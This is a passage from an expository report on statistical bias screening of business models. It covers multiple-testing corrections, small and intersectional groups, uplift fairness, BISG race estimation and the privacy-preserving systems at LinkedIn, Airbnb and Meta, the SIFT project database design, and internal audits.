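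LiFT's test on public census data shows why the size of a gap needs attention separately from its statistical significance. The model's true positive rate was 51% for women and 59% for men, while its false positive rate was 7% for women and 17% for men. Both gaps were significant in the permutation test, but the gap in false positive rates is much larger in relative terms. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi also calculated an index of inequality, which was 0.003 for true positives and 0.091 for false positives. A firm could track such an index over time, but few managers would know what a value of 0.091 meant for customers.

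### False alarms from many tests

A firm that runs four tests on each of 300 models runs 1,200 tests. At the 5% significance level, about 60 of them would flag a disparity even if none existed.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each test must then be significant at about the 0.004% level, and the chance of even one false alarm across all 1,200 is at most 5%. The correction also makes real disparities harder to detect. With groups of 80,000 and 20,000 customers, a gap in selection rates must be about 1.5 percentage points to be significant, instead of 0.7.

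The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the tests by *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if only chance were at work. It then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest *p*-value is no more than 0.05 × *k* / 1,200, and flags the first *k* tests. If it flags 80 tests, the cut-off is about 0.33%. Under standard conditions, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tests to 5% or less. That suits a screen, since a firm with time for the full reviews can tolerate some false alarms. The firm could also retest flagged projects on new data, which would reduce 60 false alarms to about three.

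Strict corrections require many shuffles in permutation tests. If a firm shuffles the data 1,000 times, it can't reliably distinguish a *p*-value of 0.1% from one of 0.004%. It would need at least 24,000 shuffles to apply the Bonferroni correction to 1,200 tests. A sensible compromise is to run a small number of shuffles for every test, then many more for those with suspicious results.

For *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases* (2020), Law, Du and colleagues interviewed 11 modellers at a large technology company, seven of whom worked on personalised advertising or email marketing. Ten of the 11 said automatic bias detection would be useful, and some described relying on hunches and checking possible biases one by one. The researchers suggest that a tool could hide gaps that are not statistically significant. This would save time, but it would also hide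 many disparities that affect small groups.

### Small and overlapping groups

Suppose a model selects 30% of customers overall but only 20% of a group for which the screen has 50 records. The disparate impact ratio is about 0.67, yet an ordinary test would miss the gap roughly two times in three. A screen should therefore report "not enough data" as a separate result, so that nobody mistakes it for a pass.

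Large firms can often detect smaller gaps in selection rates by sampling more people from small groups. If a group makes up 1% of customers, a random sample of 100,000 contains only about 1,000 of its members. With selection rates near 30%, the firm would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about four points. If it instead split the sample evenly, with 50,000 people from that group and 50,000 from the rest, it would have the same chance of detecting a gap of about 0.8 points.

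If the whole customer base has too few people, the firm can combine several months of data or merge groups. Osoba and colleagues merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members for their ranking test because the test needed enough neighbouring pairs from different groups. Merging makes a shared disadvantage easier to detect, but it can hide a problem that affects only one group, or gaps that run in opposite directions.

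Testing one attribute at a time can also hide disparities. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of younger men, younger women, older men and older women. It selects 25% of younger men and older women, and 35% of younger women and older men. The selection rate is 30% for men, women, younger customers and older customers, but older women are selected at about 0.71 times the rate of older men.

Combining attributes quickly produces many groups. Two sexes, five age bands, six racial or ethnic categories and disability status make 120 combinations, with an average of about 830 people each in a sample of 100,000 and far fewer in the rarest. Single-attribute and combined groups also overlap, so a model that treats older women badly may fail the tests for women, for older people and for older women. A firm that counts failed tests will then overestimate how many separate problems it has.

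### Offers and the missing comparison

The measures that use *Y* work best when the firm eventually learns the right answer, which it usually doesn't for a discount. An uplift model predicts how much an offer will change a customer's behaviour. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Kadıoğlu and Michalský, 2024) divides customers into four types. "Sure things" will buy or stay with or without the offer, and "lost causes" will do neither. "Persuadables" respond only if they get the offer, while "do-not-disturbs" would have stayed if the firm had left them alone.

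A fair retention campaign might aim to reach the same share of persuadable customers in each group. But if a customer gets a discount and stays, nobody can see whether they would have stayed anyway. Of the six common fairness measures that Kadıoğlu and Michalský consider, only the difference and the ratio of selection rates don't require knowing this.

Even a randomised trial cannot show exactly what share of persuadable customers a campaign reached, as Kallus and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*. Suppose 70% of customers stay without the offer and 80% stay with it. The offer might persuade 10% to stay and drive nobody away, or it might persuade 30% and drive away 20%, for example by prompting them to look at competitors' prices. The trial would produce the same figures in both cases, so it cannot show how many customers are persuadable.

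Kadıoğlu and Michalský use a model to estimate the result they can't observe for each customer. For a customer who got the offer, they subtract the predicted result without the offer from the actual result. For a customer who did not, they subtract the actual result from the predicted result with the offer. They then rank everyone by this estimated benefit and treat those at the top as the people who should have received the offer.

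Researchers tested the method on ten promotions in a Starbucks dataset of 17,000 customers. The data included what each customer spent during and outside a promotion in the same month, which provided an approximate right answer. When the budget covered 10% of customers, choosing people by the new labels closed an average of 44% of the profit gap between the original model and the best possible choice. The labels are therefore informative but far from accurate. The original models were also weak, and nine of the ten earned less than making no offers would have.

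In one promotion, the ratio of selection rates between higher- and lower-income customers was 2.7. The measures based on the new labels all fell between −0.2 and 0.2, which the researchers treat as acceptable, and they conclude that this increases confidence in the model. That conclusion seems too generous. The reported figures imply that the model selected about 15.5% of higher-income customers and 5.7% of lower-income ones, a difference of 0.098, which also falls within the range. When a campaign reaches only a tenth of customers, very few disparities will exceed a limit of 0.2. The labels also depend on the model under test, so if it underestimates how well lower-income customers respond, the labels may contain the same error.

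Kallus and Zhou avoid labelling individuals and use average effects from a trial instead. Let *Z* = 1 if the model selects a customer, and let *τ* be the average effect of the offer on customers with the same characteristics. If the offer never drives anyone away, the share of persuadable customers in group *a* whom the model selects is

TPR = P(*Z* = 1 | *A* = *a*) × E[*τ* | *A* = *a*, *Z* = 1] / E[*τ* | *A* = *a*].

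The table applies this formula to an invented retention offer.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model selects | 40% | 20% |
| Effect of the offer on those selected | 15 points | 15 points |
| Effect of the offer on everyone else | 5 points | 5 points |
| Persuadable customers selected | 67% | 43% |

The offer works equally well for selected customers in both age groups, but the model misses more of the older customers whom the offer would have persuaded to stay. To measure this, the firm has to randomly give or withhold the offer among both the customers the model would select and those it would reject.

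The firm cannot directly check the assumption that the offer drives nobody away, so Kallus and Zhou also calculate how much their estimates could change if it were wrong. If the offer might drive away up to 5% of either the selected or the rejected customers, the model could be reaching 50% to 73% of persuadable younger customers and 27% to 50% of older ones. Younger customers would still do at least as well as older customers. If the offer might drive away more than 5%, the firm could no longer be sure which group its model favoured.

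## Screening without demographic records

To compare groups, a firm has to know which customers belong to each. Many firms record age, and some record sex, but few have data on race, religion or disability for more than a small share of their customers.

American lenders may not collect race from applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans in the way they do for mortgages (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). They may ask applicants to volunteer it, but only to check compliance (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). Health plans often lack the data because it is expensive to collect and patients fear that an answer could be used against them. Telephone companies and shops usually have no business reason to ask, and customers may wonder why they are being asked.

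### Asking, buying and testing from outside

A voluntary survey is the most direct solution, but the people who answer may be unrepresentative. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity. In an internal analysis of those answers, 34.6% of white members and 33.4% of Black members held senior jobs. Osoba and colleagues estimated shares of 23.3% and 21.9% for a random sample of US members. The gap between the groups is similar, but respondents seem to be much more senior than members in general.

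LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected results had the right direction, but their size was hard to estimate accurately, and the team would have had to repeat the work for every model it tested.

A firm can also buy demographic data from a marketing company. The seller may have estimated the data from names, addresses or purchases, and the firm would not know how large the errors are. Buying the data also leaves the firm with a permanent list of its customers' supposed race.

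A firm can screen for bias without labelling individual customers by comparing areas, such as mostly Black neighbourhoods with mostly white ones, as The Markup did for broadband. This works well when the decision depends on place, but it can miss unequal treatment of people who live on the same street.

A firm can test for bias without demographic records by sending the same request from matched fictitious customers with different names. This works for a chatbot or a loan enquiry, but not for a churn model, because an invented customer has no years of bills and calls. Copying a real customer's record and changing the race wouldn't help either if the model has no field for race, because the score would stay the same even if the model relied heavily on proxies.

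A firm can estimate the race of customers in the United States from their names and addresses. These details give very little information about disability, so the firm will usually have to ask customers about it or test its decisions with fictitious customers.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability of each race or ethnicity from a person's surname and place of residence. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it to study differences in health care, and American regulators later used it in lending cases. For race *r*, surname *s* and place *g*, the formula is

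P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*),

where the sum covers every race *r′*. The method starts with the racial mix of people who have the surname, P(*r* | *s*), and updates it with P(*g* | *r*), the share of each race's national population that lives in the place. Both come from public census tables.

The table works through one customer with invented figures. The usual version has six categories, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

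| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with this surname | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Share of the group's national population living in this ZIP code | 0.002% | 0.010% | 0.004% |
| Product of the two figures | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Product divided by the total of 0.53 | 21% | 75% | 4% |

Based on surname alone, the customer is more likely to be white than Black. The address raises the probability that the customer is Black from 40% to 75%, because a Black American is five times as likely as a white American to live in that ZIP code.

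BISG assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. Asian Americans with Vietnamese surnames, for example, may live in different places from those with Indian surnames. The categories are also coarse. The census tables LinkedIn uses have no separate group for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, a category the US government added to its standard in 2024.

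To measure a disparity, the firm doesn't have to decide which race each customer is. It can count the customer in the table as 0.75 of a Black customer, 0.21 of a white one and 0.04 of another race. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that customer *i* belongs to group *j*, and *Y*ᵢ is 1 if that customer gets the offer and 0 otherwise, the group's estimated selection rate is

Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ*Y*ᵢ / Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 75% probability of being Black, and 20% of them get a discount. Another 1,000 each have a 10% probability, and 30% of them get the discount. The estimated number of Black customers is 750 + 100 = 850, and the estimated number with a discount is 150 + 30 = 180, a rate of 21.2%. For everyone else the rate is 320 / 1,150, or 27.8%. The estimated disparate impact ratio is 0.76, which is below 0.8 and therefore low enough to flag the project under the four-fifths rule.

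### When the estimate has the wrong size or sign

A common alternative is to assign each person a single race if its estimated probability exceeds a threshold, and to leave out everyone else. Chen and colleagues show how this can exaggerate a disparity, using an example of two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. Group A has 70 members in the first and 30 in the second, and everyone else belongs to group B. If group membership is estimated from address alone, a 50% threshold assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group.

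The first two rows below are Chen and colleagues' examples. The third is an invented discount aimed mainly at the second neighbourhood. Gaps are group A's rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

| Decision | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood | True gap | Gap using a threshold | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, depends only on neighbourhood | A 100%, B 100% | A 0%, B 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
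| Loan, B does better than its neighbours | A 70%, B 80% | A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Discount, B does worse than its neighbours | A 40%, B 10% | A 70%, B 40% | 18 | −18 | −7 |

In the discount example, group B gets fewer offers in both neighbourhoods and overall, but both methods show group B getting more. This happens because most of group B lives where the firm makes more offers, and address-based estimates count offers to its neighbours as offers to group B.

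Weighting is exactly right in the first example because neighbours get the same result whatever their race. In general, as the sample grows, the error in the weighted rate for group *u* approaches

−E[Cov(1{*A* = *u*}, *Y* | *Z*)] / P(*A* = *u*),

where *A* is the person's true group, 1{*A* = *u*} equals 1 for members of group *u* and 0 for others, and *Z* is the information used to estimate race. The covariance measures whether, among people with the same surname and address, members of the group get better or worse results than others. If they get worse results, weighting makes the group's rate look too high.

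A model with no data on race can still produce such a difference, because two neighbours with the same surname may differ in payment method or time as a customer, and those features may be related to race. Estimating race from every feature the model used would remove the error, but the firm would need a dataset that contained both race and all those features.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. The data had no surnames, so the team estimated race from the census tract alone. Thresholds overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Weighting understates a gap when lenders approve white applicants more often than Black or Hispanic applicants from the same tract, which was the case in the tracts where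 most people lived. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, and critics argued that the method exaggerates disparities. Chen and colleagues' results support that criticism when BISG is used with thresholds, but suggest that a firm using weights may underestimate disparities.

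Kallus and colleagues ask what a firm can conclude if it makes no assumption about how outcomes vary among people with the same surname and address. Suppose half the people in a neighbourhood get an offer and 30% of them belong to group B. All or none of group B might have received one, so the group's selection rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If group B made up 80% of the neighbourhood, its rate would have to be between 37.5% and 62.5%. To narrow either range, the firm would need a better predictor of race or of the outcome, or a further assumption, because adding more customers with the same mix would not help.

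They calculated these limits for a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, estimating race from county and income. The ranges were wide and included zero, so it was impossible to tell from the data which group had the higher approval rate. They also tested a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, this time using genetic data, which predicts race much more accurately. This was enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the model identified Asian patients less often than others.

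When these limits are wide, a firm that uses a weighted estimate is relying on an assumption about how similar neighbours' results are. It can partly check that assumption against the customers who have stated their race. Wide limits alone don't mean that the estimate is probably wrong, because they allow for extreme cases, such as a neighbourhood where every offer goes to one race.

### LinkedIn's encrypted test

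LinkedIn uses weighted estimates in a system called Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation, or PPRE. One team handles the race estimates, and the product team holds the model's scores and outcomes. The system lets them compute group results without either team seeing the other's data about an identifiable member.

1. The demographic team takes the self-reports from about 6% of US members and adds noise. Each answer has a 5.26% chance of changing to another category at random, so nobody can be sure that a recorded answer is the one the member gave.
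2. It combines these answers with BISG estimates for other members. It also slightly lowers probabilities above 82.5%, since a near-certain value might reveal that a member had answered the survey.
3. Both teams encrypt their member IDs. The demographic team sends its encrypted table to the product team and deletes the readable version. The product team adds its own layer of encryption to the IDs, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
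4. The product team sends over its own encrypted IDs and outcomes, and the demographic team adds a second layer to those IDs. The order of the two layers makes no difference to the result, so the same member has the same doubly encrypted ID in both tables. The demographic team matches the rows and then deletes the IDs.
5. The demographic team can now read the race probabilities, but not whose they are. It multiplies them by the encrypted outcomes and adds up the results for each group. The encryption allows this arithmetic without revealing the outcomes.
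6. The product team decrypts the group totals and divides them to get each group's average. To hide the totals themselves, the demographic team has already multiplied the top and bottom of each fraction by the same random number, which cancels out.

The teams then delete the individual data and the keys. Someone could still work out one member's data by running a test twice, leaving that member out the second time, and comparing the results. Rules on minimum group size and approval guard against this.

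Osoba and colleagues checked the arithmetic by running the ranking test on 40,000 artificial searches with known answers. The encrypted results were within 0.0003 of the correct values, which shows that the encryption doesn't distort the calculation. It doesn't show that the estimates of race are accurate.

LinkedIn has published two tests by race, one of its member-ranking system and one of its recommendation system. Both used PPRE, and neither found a significant disparity. LinkedIn classed bias in the recommendation system as low under its lenient overlap rule because the 96% confidence intervals of all six groups overlapped.

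When a customer's surname and address fit several groups about equally well, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) counts that customer almost equally towards each of them. This pulls the groups' estimated results together and makes a disparity harder to detect. Suppose two groups of equal size have true selection rates of 30% and 20%, and within each group, selection does not depend on surname or address. If BISG gave every customer an 80% probability of belonging to their more likely group, and those probabilities were accurate, the estimated gap would be 3.6 percentage points instead of 10. With probabilities of 60%, it would be 0.4 points.

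The confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in BISG. LinkedIn has not adjusted the method to its own members, and can check it only against those who answered the survey, who are not representative. Adding first names did not meaningfully improve the method. The ranking test also assumes that the races of members listed next to each other are unrelated, although a search may well group people from the same area.

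The recommendation test left out members outside the United States and residents of some states with restrictive privacy laws. These exclusions probably explain why all six groups scored below 80% of the overall average. The published definition of the measure compares each group with that average, so all six could have failed under a strict enough limit. LinkedIn instead relied on the overlap between groups and treated the comparison with the average as background.

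Taken together, the results are reasonable evidence against a very large disparity among the members tested. They say little about a modest one.

PPRE was also expensive to build. Testing and debugging cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable system run by one team. But LinkedIn can use the same estimates of race for every model it tests, so the expense makes more sense for a firm with hundreds of models than for one with five.

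### Airbnb and Meta

Airbnb measures race as other people perceive it. This suits its problem, since hosts who turn guests away because of race act on the race they perceive. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind Project Lighthouse, which the company began using in 2020. An outside partner looks at each guest's photo and first name and records a perceived race.

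Before that, Airbnb blurs or removes details in the booking records until several guests share each combination, such as one acceptance and two rejections. Otherwise, anyone who knew a guest's unique combination could find that guest's row. Airbnb also alters some race labels so that guests with the same combination do not all have the same perceived race. Encryption prevents Airbnb from linking the labels to named guests. Basu and colleagues found that this protection increased the smallest effect they could reliably detect by 0% to 20%, which a larger sample can offset.

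Project Lighthouse has found a racial disparity in Airbnb bookings and tracked it over time. Airbnb reported that in a sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021, guests perceived to be white succeeded in booking 94.1% of the time, and the rate for guests perceived to be Black was 2.7 points lower. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) reports 2023 rates of 96.2% and 94.8%, so the gap had nearly halved, to 1.4 points. The relative gap in failed bookings shrank less. Guests perceived to be Black were about 46% more likely to fail than guests perceived to be white in 2021, and still about 37% more likely in 2023. A screen using the four-fifths rule would have missed the disparity in both years, since the ratio of success rates never fell below 0.97.

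The company still uses the system. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (2025) describes how the company checks that anonymised data remains good enough to measure these gaps.

Meta's Variance Reduction System uses estimates of race to change decisions as well as to measure them. Meta built it for housing adverts under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, and later extended it to job and credit adverts. The system compares the mix of people eligible to see an advert with the mix who saw it. If men make up half of the eligible audience but account for 40% of the views, the "variance" is 10%, because a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men for the shares to match. The system then adjusts the advertiser's bids to reduce the difference.

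*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains that Meta applies BISG to batches of viewers and adds noise to the counts. The software that adjusts bids doesn't receive any individual's race. LinkedIn adds noise earlier, to each self-report, so the protection doesn't depend on what happens to the data afterwards.

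The settlement requires the variance by estimated race to be no more than 10% for 81% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views. An outside reviewer checks the figures, but Imana and colleagues point out that Meta supplies the totals and the reviewer can't access the underlying records. They tested the system by running pairs of identical adverts, one with the adjustment and one without. The adjustment reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. The Justice Department said that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

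Meeting the target for estimated race does not guarantee balance by actual race. If an advert reached white residents of a ZIP code more often than Black residents with the same surnames, BISG would not reveal it.

### The objection to inferring race

The strongest case against these systems concerns consent, error and misuse as well as leaks. A customer who ignores a survey about race has arguably declined to disclose their race, yet BISG estimates it anyway. The estimate may be wrong, and Basu and colleagues note that revealing a false label can also cause harm. A firm might later use its fairness-testing data to choose whom to target. Osoba and colleagues accept that such harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is supposed to protect, and increase with the amount of data and how long the firm keeps it.

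Supporters of measurement argue that unless firms measure racial bias, it stays hidden and nobody can correct it. Airbnb's results support this. A guest whose request fails can't tell whether a guest of another race would have succeeded, and a 2.7-percentage-point gap in success rates shows up only across many thousands of requests.

Encryption addresses only part of the objection. LinkedIn's precautions avoid creating a ready-made list that an employee could misuse or a thief could steal, but they don't remove its ability to infer race, because any firm with its customers' names and addresses can download the census tables and run BISG in an afternoon. Whether the law allows a firm to process such data at all varies from place to place.

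The reply also depends on the test's ability to detect disparities. If the estimates are too imprecise to reveal a disparity of the size the firm cares about, customers bear the privacy risk for no benefit, and the firm may mistake the failure to find a disparity for evidence that none exists. Airbnb simulated what its anonymised data could detect before relying on it. A firm considering BISG could do the same by creating artificial outcomes with a gap of, say, five points and measuring how often the full procedure finds it. If it rarely does, a voluntary survey or a comparison of neighbourhoods may be more useful, and neither requires the firm to guess anyone's race.

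## One screening process for new and existing projects

A firm that can measure disparities still has to decide which projects to test, when to repeat the tests and where to keep the results. *System to Integrate Fairness Transparently* (Dodwell, Flynn and colleagues, 2020) presents SIFT, a step-by-step design for making these decisions across a whole company.

SIFT uses an idea from computer security, where antivirus programs rely on a shared library of known attacks. Whoever finds a new attack first can add its signature so that everyone else can check for it. SIFT is meant to do the same for bias, so that a team working with unfamiliar marketing data can see what earlier teams found in it.

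### The project database

Each project has a record in four parts. The first gives its name, description and staff, with links to similar projects and older versions. The second describes the data, including the protected attributes and any proxies the team has found. The third is a history of the model's training, detailed enough for someone else to repeat it. The fourth is the bias history, a numbered list of steps. Each step lists the protected attributes examined, the test, any correction and whether it worked.

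Software runs the statistical tests, while people choose the protected attributes, decide whether to collect more data and judge the risk. Question-and-answer guides from experts help teams make these decisions. A guide lets a lawyer answer a common question once instead of in every project, though somebody has to update the guide when the law changes.

When a team enters a new project, the software searches for similar descriptions. It removes punctuation and very common words, reduces the rest to their basic forms, and gives each word and two-word phrase a weight. The weight is high if the term is frequent in this description but rare in the others. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the weights of term *i* in two descriptions, their similarity is

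Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σᵢ *a*ᵢ² × √Σᵢ *b*ᵢ²).

The result is 1 if the two descriptions use the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no terms in common. The software lists every project that scores above a chosen threshold, and a member of the team decides which ones really are similar.

Suppose a team enters "rank customers for retention discount", and the database contains "rank customers for discount fraud" and "select subscribers for loyalty credit". If the search ignores "for", compares only single words and weights them equally, the fraud project scores 0.75 and the loyalty project scores 0. The loyalty project is almost the same as the new one, whereas a high rank in the fraud project is bad for the customer. Giving rare words more weight would lower the fraud project's score, but the loyalty project would still score 0 because it shares no words with the new one except "for".

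The human check would remove the fraud project from the list, but it wouldn't recover the loyalty project, because the team sees only the projects that matched. A search that compares meanings instead of words would probably find it, and language models now make such a search easy. A firm could also require every team to fill in a few fixed fields, such as the type of decision and whether being selected helps the customer.

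### Four pipelines

SIFT divides the work into four sequences of steps, which Dodwell and colleagues call pipelines. No project goes through all four.

| Pipeline | Projects | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | All | Search for similar projects, choose protected attributes, assess risk |
| Pre-model | New models, before training | Prepare the data, look for small groups, proxies and disparities in the target, assess risk |
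| Model-involved | New models, during training and testing | Train the model, compare results between groups, correct disparities, assess risk |
| Outcome-involved | Models in use, ready for a field trial or bought from another company | Look for changes in the data, compare results between groups, correct disparities, assess risk |

The first risk assessment covers legal, contractual and business constraints and how much the project affects customers. A project that raises no concern skips the remaining screening and continues. If a project seems too risky and has no clear remedy, it also leaves the process, and its manager has to redesign it. Every other project moves to the Pre-model or Outcome-involved pipeline, depending on whether the model already exists.

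The Pre-model checks test the data for problems that training would pass on to the model. In the Model-involved pipeline, most teams follow the company's standard sequence. A team with unusual constraints can design its own or copy one from a similar project.

### Two attempts at one discount

Dodwell and colleagues demonstrate the process with two imagined teams working on the discount for likely early adopters of a new service. The demographic data describe 45,222 real people in a public US census dataset, but the survey answers and 50 categories of consumer behaviour are simulated.

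Team A finds similar projects, talks to the people who ran them and chooses marital status, race and sex as the protected attributes. Under the company's standard settings, disparate impact ratios must be between 0.8 and 1.2, and each group must make up at least 10% of the sample. Only 5% of the people surveyed are non-white, so the team decides to collect more data and closes the project. Its record stays in the database for a year.

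In a survey of 1,000 people, 50 would be non-white, and adding 56 more non-white respondents would bring their share to 10%. The 10% rule is crude because it ignores the number of people in the group. A group of 1,000 in a sample of 20,000 fails because its share is only 5%, while a group of 20 in a sample of 200 passes with 10%.

Team B starts six months later with a new survey. It finds Team A's record, copies the protected attributes and settings, and quickly passes the first assessment. The software detects no small groups or proxies. The survey answers are within the accepted range, but the first model's ratio for sex is outside it.

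| Disparate impact ratio in | Sex | Race | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| First model | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Retrained model | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The team retrains the model with a method designed to make sex harder to infer from its predictions. The ratio rises to 0.88, and accuracy falls from 77.6% to 76.2%, which means about 320 more mistakes among the roughly 22,600 people in the test data. Legal and compliance staff read the bias history and approve the model.

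The accepted range is flawed because the same model can pass or fail depending on which group is the comparison group. If a model selected 24.5% of women and 30% of men, the ratio would be 0.82 with men as the comparison group, which passes, but 1.22 with women, which fails. An upper limit of 1.25 would give the same result either way, because 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

The paper calls copying Team A's information an important time saver. It probably would be, but the teams are imagined, and nobody measured the time saved by a real one. Team B reused Team A's choices about how to test but had to repeat the survey, which was the expensive part.

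### A model that is already running

An existing model goes straight from information gathering to the Outcome-involved pipeline. The team needs only recent customer data and the model's results, not the training data or the model itself. A firm can therefore test a model it bought, or one whose builders have left.

The software first checks whether the customers have changed. One measure that Dodwell and colleagues suggest is the Kullback–Leibler distance,

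Σₓ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)),

where *Q*(*x*) is the share of customers with value *x* in the training data and *P*(*x*) is the share now. If customers on monthly contracts fell from 55% to 40%, with everyone else on longer contracts, the distance would be about 0.045. If nothing had changed, it would be 0. When the distance exceeds the firm's threshold, the team can retrain the model or go on to test its results. If the firm no longer has the old data, summary statistics may be enough.

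The paper's only worked example of this pipeline concerns job applicants, but the steps would be the same for customers. A company wants to reuse a model to pick 500 people to interview. It tested race, sex and country of origin in its previous project, and the check shows that only the racial mix has shifted. Non-white people make up 14.0% of applicants but only 6.8% of the 500, or 34 people instead of 70. Those shares imply a disparate impact ratio of about 0.45. The company reorders the list until 14% of those selected are non-white.

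The team doesn't retest sex or country of origin because it assumes the earlier project dealt with them. This is risky because a change in any feature can alter the results for men and women, even if the number of each stays the same. The check can also miss a change. Suppose 80% of a telephone company's customers are under 65, and half of each age group used its app when the model was trained. Now 55% of younger customers use it and 30% of older ones do. The overall share is still 50%, so the distance is 0, but a model that treats app use as a sign of loyalty will now score the two groups differently.

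Dodwell and colleagues accept that the check may miss changes and recommend extra safeguards suited to each company. The obvious safeguard is to test the results for every protected attribute each time. LinkedIn's experience suggests that the extra computing would cost little.

They mention periodic checks for models in use but set no interval. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that two popular open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, test a model at a single point in time. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, by contrast, repeats its tests on a schedule and sends an alert when the confidence interval for one period falls outside an allowed range.

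Testing each period separately can miss a small, persistent gap. Suppose a firm allows a gap of 2 percentage points between groups and measures a gap of 3 points every week, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5. The interval always includes acceptable values, so no single week justifies an alert. The 2026 paper proposes a monitor that adds up small excesses. In its standard form, with *d*ₜ as the gap in week *t* and *k* as the allowance, the running total is

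*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *d*ₜ − *k*).

Here the total grows by one point a week, so an alarm set to go off when the total exceeds 4 would alert the firm in the fifth week. A lower limit would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

The 2020 version of SIFT covers neither models that learn continuously from new data nor unsupervised models, which find patterns without a target to predict. Leaving out unsupervised models matters for customer analytics, where firms often use them to sort customers into segments. A firm could still compare the offers that people in each segment receive.

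### Where the design can fail

The proxy check compares one feature with one protected attribute at a time, so it can miss features that reveal the attribute only in combination. Suppose half of each age group has a landline and half pays by check, but every older customer has both traits or neither, while every younger customer has exactly one. Neither trait alone gives any information about age group, but together they identify it perfectly. Patterns in real data are seldom this clear, but a flexible model can use weaker ones.

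Dodwell and colleagues rely on the later comparison of results to catch such proxies, since it can detect a disparity whichever features caused it. This works well if the firm knows or can reliably estimate which groups its customers belong to. Relying on the later comparison also means that finding no proxies is a poor reason to clear a project.

The demonstration also raises doubts about whether simpler proxies would be detected. The researchers made five of the simulated categories depend on sex and marital status. A single woman has a 27% chance of belonging to each, a married man has a 73% chance, and everyone else has a 50% chance. A standard test on 45,222 people should detect this relationship almost every time, but the paper reports no proxies and doesn't explain why.

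The published outline of the code has an error that may or may not be related to this result. It flags a feature when the test's output is above a threshold, but with the *p*-value the paper suggests using, it should flag outputs below the threshold. On its own, this error would have flagged the unrelated categories, so it does not explain the result. However, an error like this in shared software could affect every project in the company.

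Copied settings carry a similar risk. The discount model uses age, but Team A did not list age as a protected attribute, and Team B copied Team A's list. Neither team would have noticed if the model selected too few older customers. The simulated survey answers depend on income, which varies with age, though they do not depend on age directly. Dodwell and colleagues warn that a correction that worked on one project may not suit the next, and they want teams to consider the law and their knowledge of the business as well as past records. A firm could go further and require a minimum list of protected attributes for every project, which teams could add to but not shorten.

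Letting projects exit early creates the most serious risk, because they leave before any test. The paper's examples of projects that may need no further checks include those without demographic or geographic proxies, but the software looks for proxies only in the next pipeline. The team therefore has to guess whether its project contains any, and it usually wants to launch. Dodwell and colleagues answer that their human checks reduce the chance of harm and were never meant to catch everything.

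A firm can measure how well its early exits work by fully testing a random sample of the projects released early. Suppose 30 of its 300 projects have a serious disparity, and teams release 200 projects from screening early, including 6 of the 30. A random sample of 40 of the 200 would have about a 74% chance of including at least one of the six. Without such a sample, the firm would learn about those six disparities only from complaints.

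SIFT also deletes the records of abandoned projects after a set time. If Team B had started 14 months after Team A instead of six, it would have found nothing to copy. Failed projects may provide the most useful warnings, and storing a few pages of text costs almost nothing, so a firm seems to have little reason to delete the records unless privacy rules require it.

### Audits, checklists and model cards

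An internal audit examines one system in much greater depth. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) describes five stages: setting the scope, mapping the people and systems involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on the results. A dedicated team of employees interviews the developers, lists the ways the system could fail and ranks them by likelihood and severity. The team also tries to make the system fail. The audit can end with a plan for repairs or a decision to abandon the project.

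One imagined case is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit finds that the booth could fail autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling, although it appears harmless and might well pass a quick risk assessment.

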